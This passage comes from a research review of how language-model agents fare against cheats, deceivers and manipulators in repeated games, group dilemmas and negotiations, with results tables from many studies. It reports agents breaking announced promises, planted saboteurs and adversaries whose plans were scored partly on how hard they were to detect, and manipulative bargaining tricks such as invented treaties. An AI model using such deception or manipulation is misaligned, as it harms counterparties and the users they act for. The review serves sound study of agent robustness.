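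The Llama and Gemma behaviour, which Jung and colleagues call "passive compliance" and treat as a weakness, earns more points than retaliating against these particular opponents. The stronger extortioner enforces the multiple of 3 described earlier, so a model that always cooperates earns about 1.91 points a round. A model that retaliates until both sides defect gets 1 point a round from then on, because this extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. It is still worrying that Llama cooperated no less with extortioners than with generous partners, since this suggests that the model was not responding to how its opponent behaved.

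A one-sentence reminder that the best immediate payoff may not give the highest total increased the difference between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with the two kinds of opponent from 53 to 80 percentage points. Jung and colleagues report no improvement for Llama, but they compare its result with the average for Llama and Gemma together. Llama improved slightly on its own earlier result, as its extra cooperation after betrayal fell from 28 to 18 percentage points.

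### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

A model can also forgive too little because it misjudges its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 250 games of thirty rounds against opponents that followed one of five fixed rules. They stopped the model's written reasoning after each sentence and measured which rule it attributed to its opponent and which move it was most likely to choose.

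The model usually recognised unconditional cooperators and constant defectors. In one game with an unconditional cooperator, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. It had much more trouble recognising tit-for-tat. In almost half of the rounds against tit-for-tat, it ended its reasoning by misidentifying its opponent, and in 94.6% of these cases it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning.

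As mutual defections filled the log, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a constant defector, and its probability of defecting rose above one half. But tit-for-tat was just copying the model's own defections. With the standard payoffs, switching to cooperation would have lost the model one point in that round, then earned it 3 points instead of 1 in every later round. The model rarely tried this because its confidence grew as the match went on, whether it was right or wrong.

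### When partners keep changing

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4o by having them play each other in four social dilemmas under several arrangements. In the table, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after simulated users repeatedly switched to better-scoring models.

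| Arrangement | Average score | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| One round only | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner each round, partner's record visible | 0.32 | – |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single rounds, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games and earned the least, so it was the most clearly exploited.

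Cooperation recovered when partners met repeatedly, then fell by almost half when partners kept changing. It fell because the models didn't reward good behaviour, not because they forgave too much. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. With changing partners, they defected 80 to 100% of the time against anyone who had defected in the previous round, which corresponds to a forgiveness rate between 0 and 0.2. That is well below both thresholds, which equal 1/2 for the payoffs in this prisoner's dilemma (3, 2, 1 and 0).

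Reputation looks more useful in single-round tests by Jung and colleagues, which showed each model a stranger's public score and a short history. The models that reasoned at length cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the other models 37 points more often. A simple score may be easier to use than a record of moves, which would fit *CoopEval*'s finding that adding more records lowered cooperation.

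Mediators and contracts worked best because they leave fewer defections to forgive. A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see. For example, it might cooperate only if all players delegate. A contract attaches payments to moves so that defecting is no longer profitable. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. Contracts did not protect every model equally. Tewolde and colleagues found Claude "overly nice" under them when some partners still defected. Mediators and contracts also need an enforcer, which two agents that meet online may not have.

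### Is excess forgiveness a general trait?

The table sets the available rates against the thresholds. Some are limits or rough equivalents, because the studies measured different things.

| Model | Study and opponents | Cooperation after a defection | Compared with the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Akata and colleagues, one early defection | 0 | Below both |
| GPT-3.5 | Fontana and colleagues, mostly defecting | 0.2–0.4 (all rounds) | Around 1/3 |
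| GPT-4o's written strategies | Willis and colleagues, aggressive strategies | 0.15–0.50 | Probably below 1/3 |
| gpt-4o-mini | Payne and Alloui-Cros, mostly classic rules | 0.16 | Below both |
| gpt-4o-mini | The same study, mostly language models | 0.47 | Between them |
| Claude 3 Haiku | The same study, mostly language models | 0.63 | Above both |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same study, both settings | 0.03–0.09 | Below both |
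| Qwen3-8B | Jung and colleagues, extortionate and generous rules | At most 0.07 | Below both |
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same study | At least 0.28 | Unclear, possibly above |
| Six models, most of them recent | Tewolde and colleagues, changing partners | 0–0.2 | Below 1/2, where both lie |

Excess forgiveness is therefore not a general trait of language models. Only Claude 3 Haiku is clearly above both thresholds, and gpt-4o-mini's rate changed more with the other players than many models' rates differ from one another. The unforgiving models include GPT-4, an early model, and much more recent ones, so there is no simple trend with time. Most of the forgiving models are small or old, though, so the leading models of late 2026 may not share this weakness.

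A model's own previous move may matter more than its partner's. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured both effects in five models. Claude, GPT, Gemini 3.5 and Grok cooperated more after a partner had cooperated, while Qwen cooperated less. But in all five, the tendency to repeat their own previous move was stronger than the effect of the partner's move. The difference was small in Claude and large in the others. This tendency can make a model look too forgiving while it is cooperating, and unforgiving once it has started to defect.

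### When forgiving is the better choice

Strategies that rarely forgive defection are safe against cheats but lose points when players make mistakes. Willis and colleagues tested this by reversing each move with 10% probability. The table gives the points per round for the strategies each model wrote from the basic prompt.

| Match | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperative strategies, no errors | 3.00 each | 2.99 each |
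| Two cooperative strategies, 10% errors | 2.62 each | 2.07 each |
| Cooperative against aggressive, no errors | 1.55 to 2.09 | 1.41 to 1.42 |
| Cooperative against aggressive, 10% errors | 1.69 to 2.17 | 1.53 to 1.45 |

Two players who always try to cooperate would still average 2.89 points a round with this many errors. Retaliation for accidental defections therefore lowered the scores of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies by about 0.27 points a round and Claude's by about 0.82. Retaliating kept Claude's strategies level with aggressive opponents but lost them points against each other. Which set of strategies is better depends on how often an agent expects to meet a defector and how often cooperative partners defect by mistake.

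Models seem to adjust in the right direction. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting a random player back into their tournament, gpt-4o-mini's forgiveness rate rose from 0.16 to 0.23 and Gemini's from 0.03 to 0.11, though both stayed below 1/3.

Talking also helps players recover from errors. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma-3-12B played each other for 30 rounds, with 10% of moves reversed. In one game without messages, each agent retaliated just as the other tried to cooperate, and by the end both were defecting continuously. In a game with messages, one agent said it would defect but hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both were cooperating again within two rounds.

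Across the games, messages raised an ordinary agent's probability of cooperating after mutual defection from 0.09 to 0.22. Even 0.22 is below 1/3, and it measures how often agents resume cooperating after both have defected, not how they respond when a partner defects while they cooperate. It therefore doesn't show that messages made them exploitable.

### What a fixed opponent leaves out

A fixed rule can react to the last few moves, but the rule itself never changes. Retaliation can't change how a constant defector plays, so these experiments show how a model responds to cheating but not whether its response would deter a cheat that learns. Claude 3 Haiku's measured averages suggest that an opponent would gain by alternating against it, but it never faced one that could discover this. Many of the rules are also famous. Models in the tournaments sometimes guessed that their opponent was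 playing tit-for-tat, and they are unlikely to recognise a new kind of cheat as easily.

Fixed rules also can't send messages, so they can't apologise, make excuses or promise to reform. In their experiments with messages, Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive. These agents promised cooperation in 89% of the rounds in which they defected. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points against an ordinary agent's 1.55, less than the 2.33 that two ordinary agents each earned together. But the deceptive agents defected almost constantly, so their promises soon became worthless. Tests against fixed rules or these crude deceivers can't show how a model would fare against a more patient liar that keeps most of its promises.

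## Group games with one greedy or deceptive member

Shi and colleagues studied groups of five agents in which one cheat had several victims or several cheats shared one victim. The agents played ten rounds together and announced their moves before making them.

In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan stating its intended move and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their moves in a fixed order, each reading the earlier announcements before making its own. Finally, each agent read all five announcements and privately chose its real move, which could differ from the one it had announced. After the round, the agents saw everyone's moves and rated their trust in each of the others from 1 to 5.

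Some groups had five copies of one model. Others mixed two of the three models in the study, which were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama-4-Maverick. Each arrangement ran 20 times. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own payoff but told none of them to deceive.

### One Llama among GPTs or Claudes

The clearest exploitation came in the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner who eats it and adds 8 to the bill, while a cheap dish is worth 5 and adds 2. Each diner earns 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets a dish worth 5 more and pays only a fifth of the extra cost, which is 1.2. The switch earns that diner 3.8 and costs each of the other four 1.2, whatever they order.

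The table gives average points per round when the lone agent announced first.

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPTs | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claudes | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPTs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One GPT, four Claudes | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One GPT, four Llamas | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llamas | 5.99 | 1.95 |

How often each model ordered the cheap dish can also be calculated from these averages. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so an expensive order earns 5 more than a cheap one in the same round. The gap of 1.55 between Llama and the GPTs therefore means that Llama ordered the expensive dish 31 percentage points less often than they did. Llama's score of 0.82 is possible only if the GPTs ordered the expensive dish almost every time and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. The Claudes also ordered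 the expensive dish almost every time, and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 52% of its rounds with them.

A diner who always orders the expensive meal is guaranteed at least 2 points a round. Llama earned 1.18 points less than that in a group with GPTs and 1.98 less in a group with Claudes. Each Claude grouped with Llama earned 0.62 points more than it did in a group of only Claudes.

GPT and Claude both kept ordering the expensive dish, so neither could exploit the other, and each earned 2 points when it could have earned 3. In the first round they mostly promised to order the cheap dish, but these false promises later became less common.

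GPT's exploitation of Llama reversed in one arrangement. When two Llamas played with three GPTs, the Llamas earned 4.38 and the GPTs 1.53, which means the GPTs chose the cheap option in about 90% of rounds. Shi and colleagues don't explain why. Two Llamas among three Claudes still did badly, earning 0.64 against the Claudes' 3.34. GPT-5.2 can therefore be exploited too, and how two models treat each other in one arrangement is a poor guide to how they will behave in another.

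### Did Llama believe false promises?

Shi and colleagues think Llama treats an announcement as a commitment and adjusts its own order to it, while GPT and Claude treat announcements as talk that doesn't bind the speaker. A Llama agent that hears four false promises to order the cheap meal would then order it too and help pay for the others' expensive meals.

The GPTs' behaviour fits this account, since their announcements were deceptive 79% of the time. But the Claudes' announcements were deceptive only 14% of the time. They mostly said they would order the expensive dish and then did so, yet Llama ordered the cheap dish more often with them than with the GPTs. Llama also didn't seem to trust the GPTs. Over the first five rounds, it gave them an average trust rating of 1.2, where 1 means certain to defect or lie. And in groups made up only of Llamas, the agents announced expensive orders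 and then ordered the cheap dish almost every time, so they can't have believed one another's announcements.

A simpler explanation for much of the loss is that Llama tends to order cheap and only partly stops when its partners don't. It nearly always ordered cheap when playing with other Llamas, and still did so in a third to a half of rounds with agents that hardly ever did. If so, its main weakness is that it keeps cooperating after betrayal, and false beliefs matter less.

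Llama did even worse when it announced last. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.23 among GPTs and from 0.02 to −0.10 among Claudes. According to Shi and colleagues, an agent that takes announcements at face value is misled more when it has more of them to read. However, every agent reads all five announcements before it orders, so announcing last gives an agent extra information only when it writes its own announcement. The drop among Claudes is negligible, but the larger drop among GPTs came with a rise in Llama's share of cheap orders from about 31% to about 58%, and the cause is unclear.

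### Smaller effects in other games

The same models also played five other games, and a lone Llama lost much less in most of them. In the Public Goods game, each of five players has 5 tokens and can put any number into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. For each token contributed, the giver loses 0.7 and each of the other four players gains 0.3. A player that contributed all 5 tokens while the others contributed none would lose 3.5, almost as much as a player loses by ordering the cheap meal in the Diner's Dilemma. But a lone Llama among Claudes earned 4.85 to their 5.21. The gap was small because Llama contributed only about a third of a token more than they did. Even in all-Llama groups, the players contributed less than one token each.

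Weakest Link, by contrast, offers little opportunity for exploitation because everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. A player that tries harder than the rest wastes the extra effort without benefiting anyone. The largest gap in this game was 0.38.

The El Farol Bar game produced some of the largest gaps in Shi and colleagues' full results, though they also describe the gaps in this game as small. Going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise, while staying at home earns nothing. A lone Claude among Llamas averaged 7.40 and the Llamas 0.04. Claude did not exploit the Llamas, which had earned just as little in groups of their own, where they also stayed at home. Similarly, in a fishing game, a lone GPT that announced last caught 3.83 fish a round to the Llamas' 1.98. Five Llamas together had averaged only 2.05 each, so the GPT was taking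 fish that Llamas habitually leave in the lake.

### Promises broken in a single round

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, measured how often models break promises when there are no other live players. It gave nine models single-round versions of the same six games. The experimenters wrote all the announcements, including the one attributed to the model, and the model then chose its actual move. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases.

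Many of these broken promises would have hurt no one. Models broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only by harming the group. When breaking a promise would help the group but hurt the model itself, models broke it 27.7% of the time, for instance by catching fewer fish than announced to save the lake. All these figures were calculated on the assumption that the other players would have kept their promises, which the games with live players show is unlikely.

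The two studies' findings on intent seem to conflict. A judge model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises in the single-round games and found that most models usually did not acknowledge breaking their promises. In the ten-round groups that deceived most, the private plan already included the deviation in more than 90% of cases. Different prompts probably explain the conflict. The ten-round prompt asked each agent in advance what it would do and what it would say, while the single-round prompt assigned a promise and asked only for a move and a brief reason. Breaking an assigned promise is also weak evidence of a plan to deceive.

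### A greedy party in a six-way negotiation

In the other studies, the experimenters planted an adversary. In an early precedent, *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi and colleagues changed the board game Diplomacy so that countries earn points by keeping fewer armies than their territory could support. Agents built on the best models of the time achieved high total welfare but were exploitable, because a country that disarms to earn points has little defence if a neighbour attacks.

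In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues had six GPT-4 agents negotiate over a large building project. The parties included a developer, a ministry that funds the project and an environmental group. They had to settle five issues, such as the size of the grant and the location of the facilities, which gave 720 possible deals. Each party had a secret score for every option and a minimum total it would accept. After each agent had spoken four times, the developer proposed a final deal. It passed if at least five parties, including the developer and the ministry, reached their minimum. Only about 55 of the 720 deals met that test.

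The experimenters told ordinary agents to look for a balanced deal and accommodate the others. They told a greedy agent to maximise its own score while still reaching agreement. A saboteur scored highest if there was no deal, and they told it to isolate one party by pushing for terms that party would oppose but others might support.

| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in a valid deal |
|---|---|
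| All six compromise | 81% |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions on the project | 57% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% |
| Greedy developer | 27% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% |

Each arrangement ran only 20 times, so the fall from 81% to 57% is a difference of about five negotiations and could be partly chance. The fall to 27% is too large to attribute to chance.

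A failed negotiation hurt everyone who wanted a deal, but a successful one could favour the greedy party. In one transcript, the greedy environmental group had pressed for the strictest environmental terms, and the other parties had accepted them. The developer also agreed and proposed a deal worth 49 points to itself, below its minimum of 55, because it was counting on a bonus that it would receive only if all parties agreed. Good bargaining, which requires no deception, also helped the greedy agent win concessions. In another exchange, it offered to support the others on issues that were worth nothing to it.

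A saboteur that chose its own target tended to make proposals clearly at odds with the majority's. Other agents noticed this in their private notes and often stayed with the majority. A saboteur with an assigned target was more effective, especially when its preferences matched those of the developer and the ministry. The three could then form a coalition, and the target scored lower in the final deal.

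In *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o Mini and open models. Their results suggest why a greedy developer is so harmful. Only the developer can propose the final deal, and the other parties' votes follow automatically from their scores, so those parties can influence the outcome only by persuading the developer. In many versions of the game, a developer that never spoke to the others did about as well as one that negotiated, because it could guess their preferences from the public description. The success rate may therefore depend more on how well the developer guesses than on how well the group deals with a greedy member.

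The reproduction also found that small models accidentally leaked their private notes. Agents are supposed to mark off these notes from their public statements, but models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often got the format wrong, and the software then showed the notes to everyone. A greedy co-agent could therefore learn such a model's plans without deceiving it. These leaks occurred in 38.8% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 45.8% of those from Qwen2.5-7B.

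### Running down a shared resource

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used GovSim, a simulation in which four agents share a resource such as a fishery or a pasture. In each round, the agents discuss how much to take and then decide. The resource recovers if they show restraint and collapses if they take too much. One agent had instructions to behave in one of six uncooperative ways, ranging from quiet overfishing and false promises to threats and panic buying.

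Before play, a model wrote several plans for this adversary, setting out what to say and how much to take in each round. Other steps removed plans that broke the rules and scored the rest on how much they would gain, how persuasive they were and how hard they would be to detect. The best plan was then revised after every round in light of the conversation. With planning alone, the group reached 51.1% of the cooperative level on a combined measure of how well it was doing. Adding the scoring step lowered this to 27.0%. Studies that give an adversary only a sentence or two of instructions probably underestimate what the same model could do.

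The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the resource lasted on average, with all four agents using the same model.

| Model | All cooperative | One uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When one agent was uncooperative, the resource collapsed within 1 to 7 rounds. When all agents were cooperative, only those using the two GPT models preserved it for all 12 rounds. Mistral-7B agents destroyed it in the first round even without an adversary, so their early collapse with one is not evidence of exploitation.

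Even for the GPT models, a collapse doesn't show that the other agents were gullible, because an agent that takes enough can exhaust a resource however wary its partners are. If the others hold back, they may only delay this. In the tests with GPT-4.1-mini, open greed and grabbing first caused the fastest collapses, and the resource lasted longer with a lying agent. Lies may still matter because they delay the other agents' response. In the published version of the study, Kulshreshtha and colleagues add that defences based on language models detected some uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

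### A false promise in the Stag Hunt

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a four-player Stag Hunt, in which one dishonest member is certain to prevent the group from getting the best outcome. Each player says one word and then chooses to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each earns 10. A player who hunts hare always earns 3, and a player who hunts stag earns nothing if anyone else hunts hare. The adversary was a program that always said "stag" and then hunted hare.

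In the first of five rounds, the other players chose to hunt stag 98% of the time. This fell to 43% in the second round, after they had seen the adversary's move, and was 38% in the last round. Without an adversary, it was still 85% in the last round.

Once the adversary has revealed itself, hunting stag is pointless. A player that switches to hare after the first round earns 0 in that round and 3 in each of the next four, an average of 2.4. Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 did almost exactly this, and models of this type averaged 2.42. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B mostly kept hunting stag, and models of that type averaged 0.45, which means they hunted hare in only about 15% of rounds.

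The messages seem to have contributed to this persistence. In the fifth round of one game, Qwen noted in its reasoning that one player had hunted hare every time. It still hunted stag again, because it gave more weight to the group's repeated talk of cooperation, which it took as a sign of growing trust.

Some models' responses were less stable. In groups of four, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched permanently to hunting hare in every game they played against the adversary, and GPT-4o sometimes hunted hare from the start. In groups of six, GPT-4o switched permanently in only 5 of 16 games and Claude in 8 of 14. Qwen was the persistent type in every group that included it.

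The researchers also tried an adversary that always said "stag" but hunted hare only half the time. This is closer to a patient liar, which tests with fixed opponents usually leave out, and the other players took longer to stop cooperating. Their share of stag choices fell from 97% in the first round to 62% in the second and 48% by the fourth. The adversary averaged 2.64 and the others 2.37, which El Mir and colleagues describe as an 11% premium, but the adversary would have earned 3 by hunting hare every time.

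### One victim or the whole group

A dishonest member can take value from others or destroy value that the whole group, including itself, would have shared. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is what agents of that kind earned in a group of the same model or in a group with no adversary, and the second is what they earned in the mixed group.

| Game | Cooperative members | Selfish members |
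|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma, one Llama and four Claudes | 2.99 → 0.02 | 2.00 → 2.62 |
| Diner's Dilemma, four Llamas and one Claude | 2.99 → 1.95 | 2.00 → 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt, one constant adversary | 8.0 → 1.5 | 8.0 → 3.0 |
| Shared resource, GPT-5-mini | 120 → about 40 | 120 → about 99 |

The last row is an estimate. Kulshreshtha and colleagues report that the average total catch per agent fell from 120 to 55.1, and they give a measure of how unequally the agents shared it. At that level of inequality, one of the four agents could have taken at most about 99, which would leave about 40 for each of the others.

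Of these games, only the Diner's Dilemma shows exploitation. The group with one Llama earned slightly more in total than a group of five Claudes, because every cheap order adds a point to the total. The group's total alone therefore doesn't show that an agent was exploited.

In the Stag Hunt and the shared-resource game, the adversary ended up worse off than if everyone had cooperated. That could deter a self-interested agent, but not a saboteur like the one in the six-way negotiation. A diner can protect itself by ordering the expensive dish, but no single player in the Stag Hunt can bring back the 10 points. The group would need a way to exclude the adversary, which the rules don't provide.

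### What the instructions do to the results

The Diner's Dilemma prompts told every agent to maximise its own payout, and ordering the expensive dish does that. GPT and Claude's behaviour therefore shows that they followed instructions, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a co-agent when acting for a user who had asked for something fair. Llama's losses are more informative, because it gave up points it had been told to earn. The same applies to the agents that kept hunting stag, whose prompt made their personal score their "sole objective".

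In the six-way negotiation, by contrast, the ordinary agents had instructions to accommodate the others, so they may have conceded to a greedy party only because they were following those instructions. The same model might hold firm under the instructions an owner would write for a price negotiation.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the stated goal. In El Mir and colleagues' tests with no adversary, the whole group hunted stag together in 77% of rounds under the ordinary prompt and in 100% when the prompt left out the number of players. In another test, each player could see only its two neighbours' messages. Groups that did not know this cooperated in every round, while groups that did know succeeded in 5% of rounds. The prompt that told players about the limit also told them to consider what the unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. That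 question may have reduced cooperation as much as knowing that messages were missing. All the players in these groups were free to cooperate and would have gained by it, so a warning intended to protect agents from a cheat could also keep them from cooperating with honest partners.

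## Two-party bargaining against a manipulative counterpart

In a sale, an agent can protect itself by refusing to deal, but then it gives up the gains from trade. A good negotiator closes deals that benefit both sides and keeps a reasonable part of the gain. The usual measure is the agent's share of the surplus, which is the total gain a deal creates.

Suppose a buyer would pay at most 100 and a seller would accept no less than 60. The surplus is then 40. If they settle at 96, the buyer gains 4 and the seller 36, so

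buyer's share = (100 − 96) / (100 − 60) = 0.1.

At a price of 80, each side's share would be 0.5. At 104, the buyer's share would be −0.1, which is worse than walking away, since a negotiation that ends without a deal counts as zero. An agent's overall share is therefore the fraction of negotiations it closes multiplied by its average share in those deals. An agent that closes half its negotiations with an average share of 0.5 gets 0.25 overall, more than the 0.1 of an agent that closes all of them with a share of 0.1, although it would rank lower by number of completed deals.

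### Scheduling meetings and buying goods

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, published in May 2026, scores this share in two tasks. In the marketplace task, the agent buys one product from a seller whose first price is always above the user's limit. In the scheduling task, the agent handles a meeting request from another person's agent. The user's agent knows how much the user likes each time slot, and the other agent's preferences are the reverse. At least three slots are free in both calendars, but the first requested time always clashes with the user's calendar. If the slots free in both calendars are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the user, booking the middle one scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.57.

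An agent can get a good result by luck if the other side makes a generous offer. Microsoft therefore also scores diligence, which is the share of the agent's decisions that match what a simple reference policy would have done at the same point. That policy gathers information before acting, opens with the proposal that suits its user best, and concedes only when better options have run out.

Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in negotiations of at most ten rounds. The counterpart was always Gemini 3 Flash, which made the first proposal. All four almost always booked the meeting or closed the deal, but the marketplace deals left the user with almost none of the surplus.

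Carelessness explains the poor marketplace outcomes of only one model, GPT-4.1, which scored below 0.5 on both outcome and diligence in 95% of tasks. The other three models were mostly diligent but still got poor outcomes in about 90% of marketplace tasks. In scheduling, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 on both measures in 90% of tasks, and GPT-4.1 did so in 63%. Average scheduling outcomes were still below 0.5, so most of Gemini's successes were probably close to that threshold.

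Gemini 3 Flash also played both sides of the marketplace task. As a buyer with a high reasoning setting, it gave up nearly all the surplus, and as a seller with a medium setting, it took nearly all of it from a copy of itself. A gap in ability can't explain that, so the cause must be the roles, the prompts or the rules. One likely cause is that the seller always opens above the buyer's limit. The first price the buyer can accept is then probably just under that limit, so a buyer that accepts it scores close to zero. By contrast, the low-bidding buyers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues studied took most of the surplus.

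### What manipulation added

Microsoft then replaced the ordinary counterparts with adversarial ones. Microsoft's documentation for the test, *Running benchmarks*, lists hand-written attacks on the user's privacy, the outcome and the agent's diligence, as well as "whimsical" attacks that a model generated in advance.

In scheduling, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused adversarial requests with any frequency, and the other three models' scores fell substantially. The agents refused more often in the marketplace. Microsoft suggests that hostile intent is harder to detect in a request that looks social.

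The marketplace scores were already near zero with ordinary sellers, so manipulative ones could hardly lower them. The benchmark also scores any price above the buyer's limit as zero, so it would not show the added loss if a manipulator pushed a buyer with a limit of 100 to pay 110. To see whether manipulation causes real losses, an experimenter has to count the deals that are worse than walking away.

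### Loss-making deals in the coffee-bean market

Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, counted deals that left a party worse off than walking away. A seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. A buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 benefited both. They had five turns to make offers, accept or walk away. A seller that sold all ten beans for $2 each would end with $20, having started with beans it valued at $40.

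The researchers wanted attacks that a human tester would not think of. They gave a model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, many of them unrelated to bargaining, and had it turn each into roughly twelve negotiation strategies, about 30,000 in all. GPT-5.1 played the buyer using these strategies. In one, based on an article about the mathematics of neural networks, the buyer says its payment software has hit a mathematical ceiling and can't go above $3 a bean. In others, the buyer cites an invented coffee treaty or weeps over its own low offers.

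| Seller | Interactions that ended in a loss for the seller |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% |

When GPT-5.1 bargained with itself for 1,000 rounds without any strategy, neither side took a loss. If its usual loss rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 1,000 rounds would be less than 1%, so the strategies almost certainly did some harm. There is no such baseline for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, and some of its losses may be plain mistakes. Some losses were severe, with the seller giving up nearly everything it had.

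The rates are low for the larger models, but they are averages over thousands of strategies, and a buyer could reuse the few that worked. Huang and colleagues don't report how often a successful strategy works again, which would matter more to an attacker than the average. This buyer also hadn't used reinforcement learning to learn which strategies work on its target.

An agent can rarely lose money and still get prices as poor as those in Microsoft's benchmark. A coffee seller that accepts $4.10 gets 0.025 of the surplus, and the deal counts as safe in the experiment. At $3.90 its share is −0.025, and the deal counts as a loss. An agent that agrees to any price within its limit would almost never make or lose money. An owner who looked only at loss-making deals would think the agent was working well.

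Huang and colleagues think the odd strategies succeed because training prepares models for the tricks that work on people. In their experiment, models resisted familiar tactics such as anchoring (opening with an extreme number) and appeals to authority. But Microsoft's summary of SocialReasoning-Bench lists appeals to authority among the tactics that worked, along with social proof and loss aversion. The results may differ because a seller can resist a tactic well enough to avoid a loss and still accept a worse deal. The invented coffee treaty is also an appeal to authority, so it is hard to separate familiar tactics from odd ones. Without loss rates for ordinary tactics, we can't tell how much the oddness contributed.

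### First offers and opening prices

A counterpart may not need to trick an agent that takes the first offer it receives. Bansal's *Magentic Marketplace* presents an open-source simulated market for studying how agents behave when their incentives differ. Microsoft reports that agents in this market accepted the first proposal up to 93% of the time without looking at alternatives, so they couldn't tell whether it was a good one.

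Opening prices also matter in longer negotiations. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the purchase of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, colour and warranty, and each side had its own private weights for them. In the 123 sedan negotiations, the final price closely followed the first price proposed and was only weakly related to the weight either side gave to price. The researchers did not set the opening prices at random, so this is a correlation, but it fits the pattern in Microsoft's marketplace, where the seller always opened high.

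The main experiment gave some agents a ranked summary of their counterpart's priorities to test whether knowing them helps. In the table, a score of 0 means the agent did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract. The two scores can add up to more than 1 because the sides care about different things.

| Who received the summary | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
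|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Information about the buyer seems to have made sellers worse off. The drop in their score from 0.45 to 0.40 is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of the gain one would expect. If the scores cover only completed deals, counting failed deals as zero lowers the seller's score further, from 0.39 to 0.31, and barely changes the buyer's.

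The informed sellers identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly in their written reasoning, but then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different options on terms such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its preferred option in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who conceded on the model or the interior did not get a higher price for doing so.

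No one in this experiment tried to manipulate anyone. The sellers conceded value without holding a false belief, so teaching them to spot lies would not have helped. The result also suggests that a greedy buyer could do well just by telling such a seller what the buyer wants.

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that models also conceded too much and were vulnerable to anchoring and strategic pressure in auctions, markets and public goods games. It compares the models' play with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Departing from equilibrium is not always a weakness. In a public goods game, the equilibrium is usually to contribute nothing, but the group is better off if everyone contributes. The comparison with adversarial opponents is therefore better evidence of exploitation than distance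 from equilibrium.

### Friendly and threatening words

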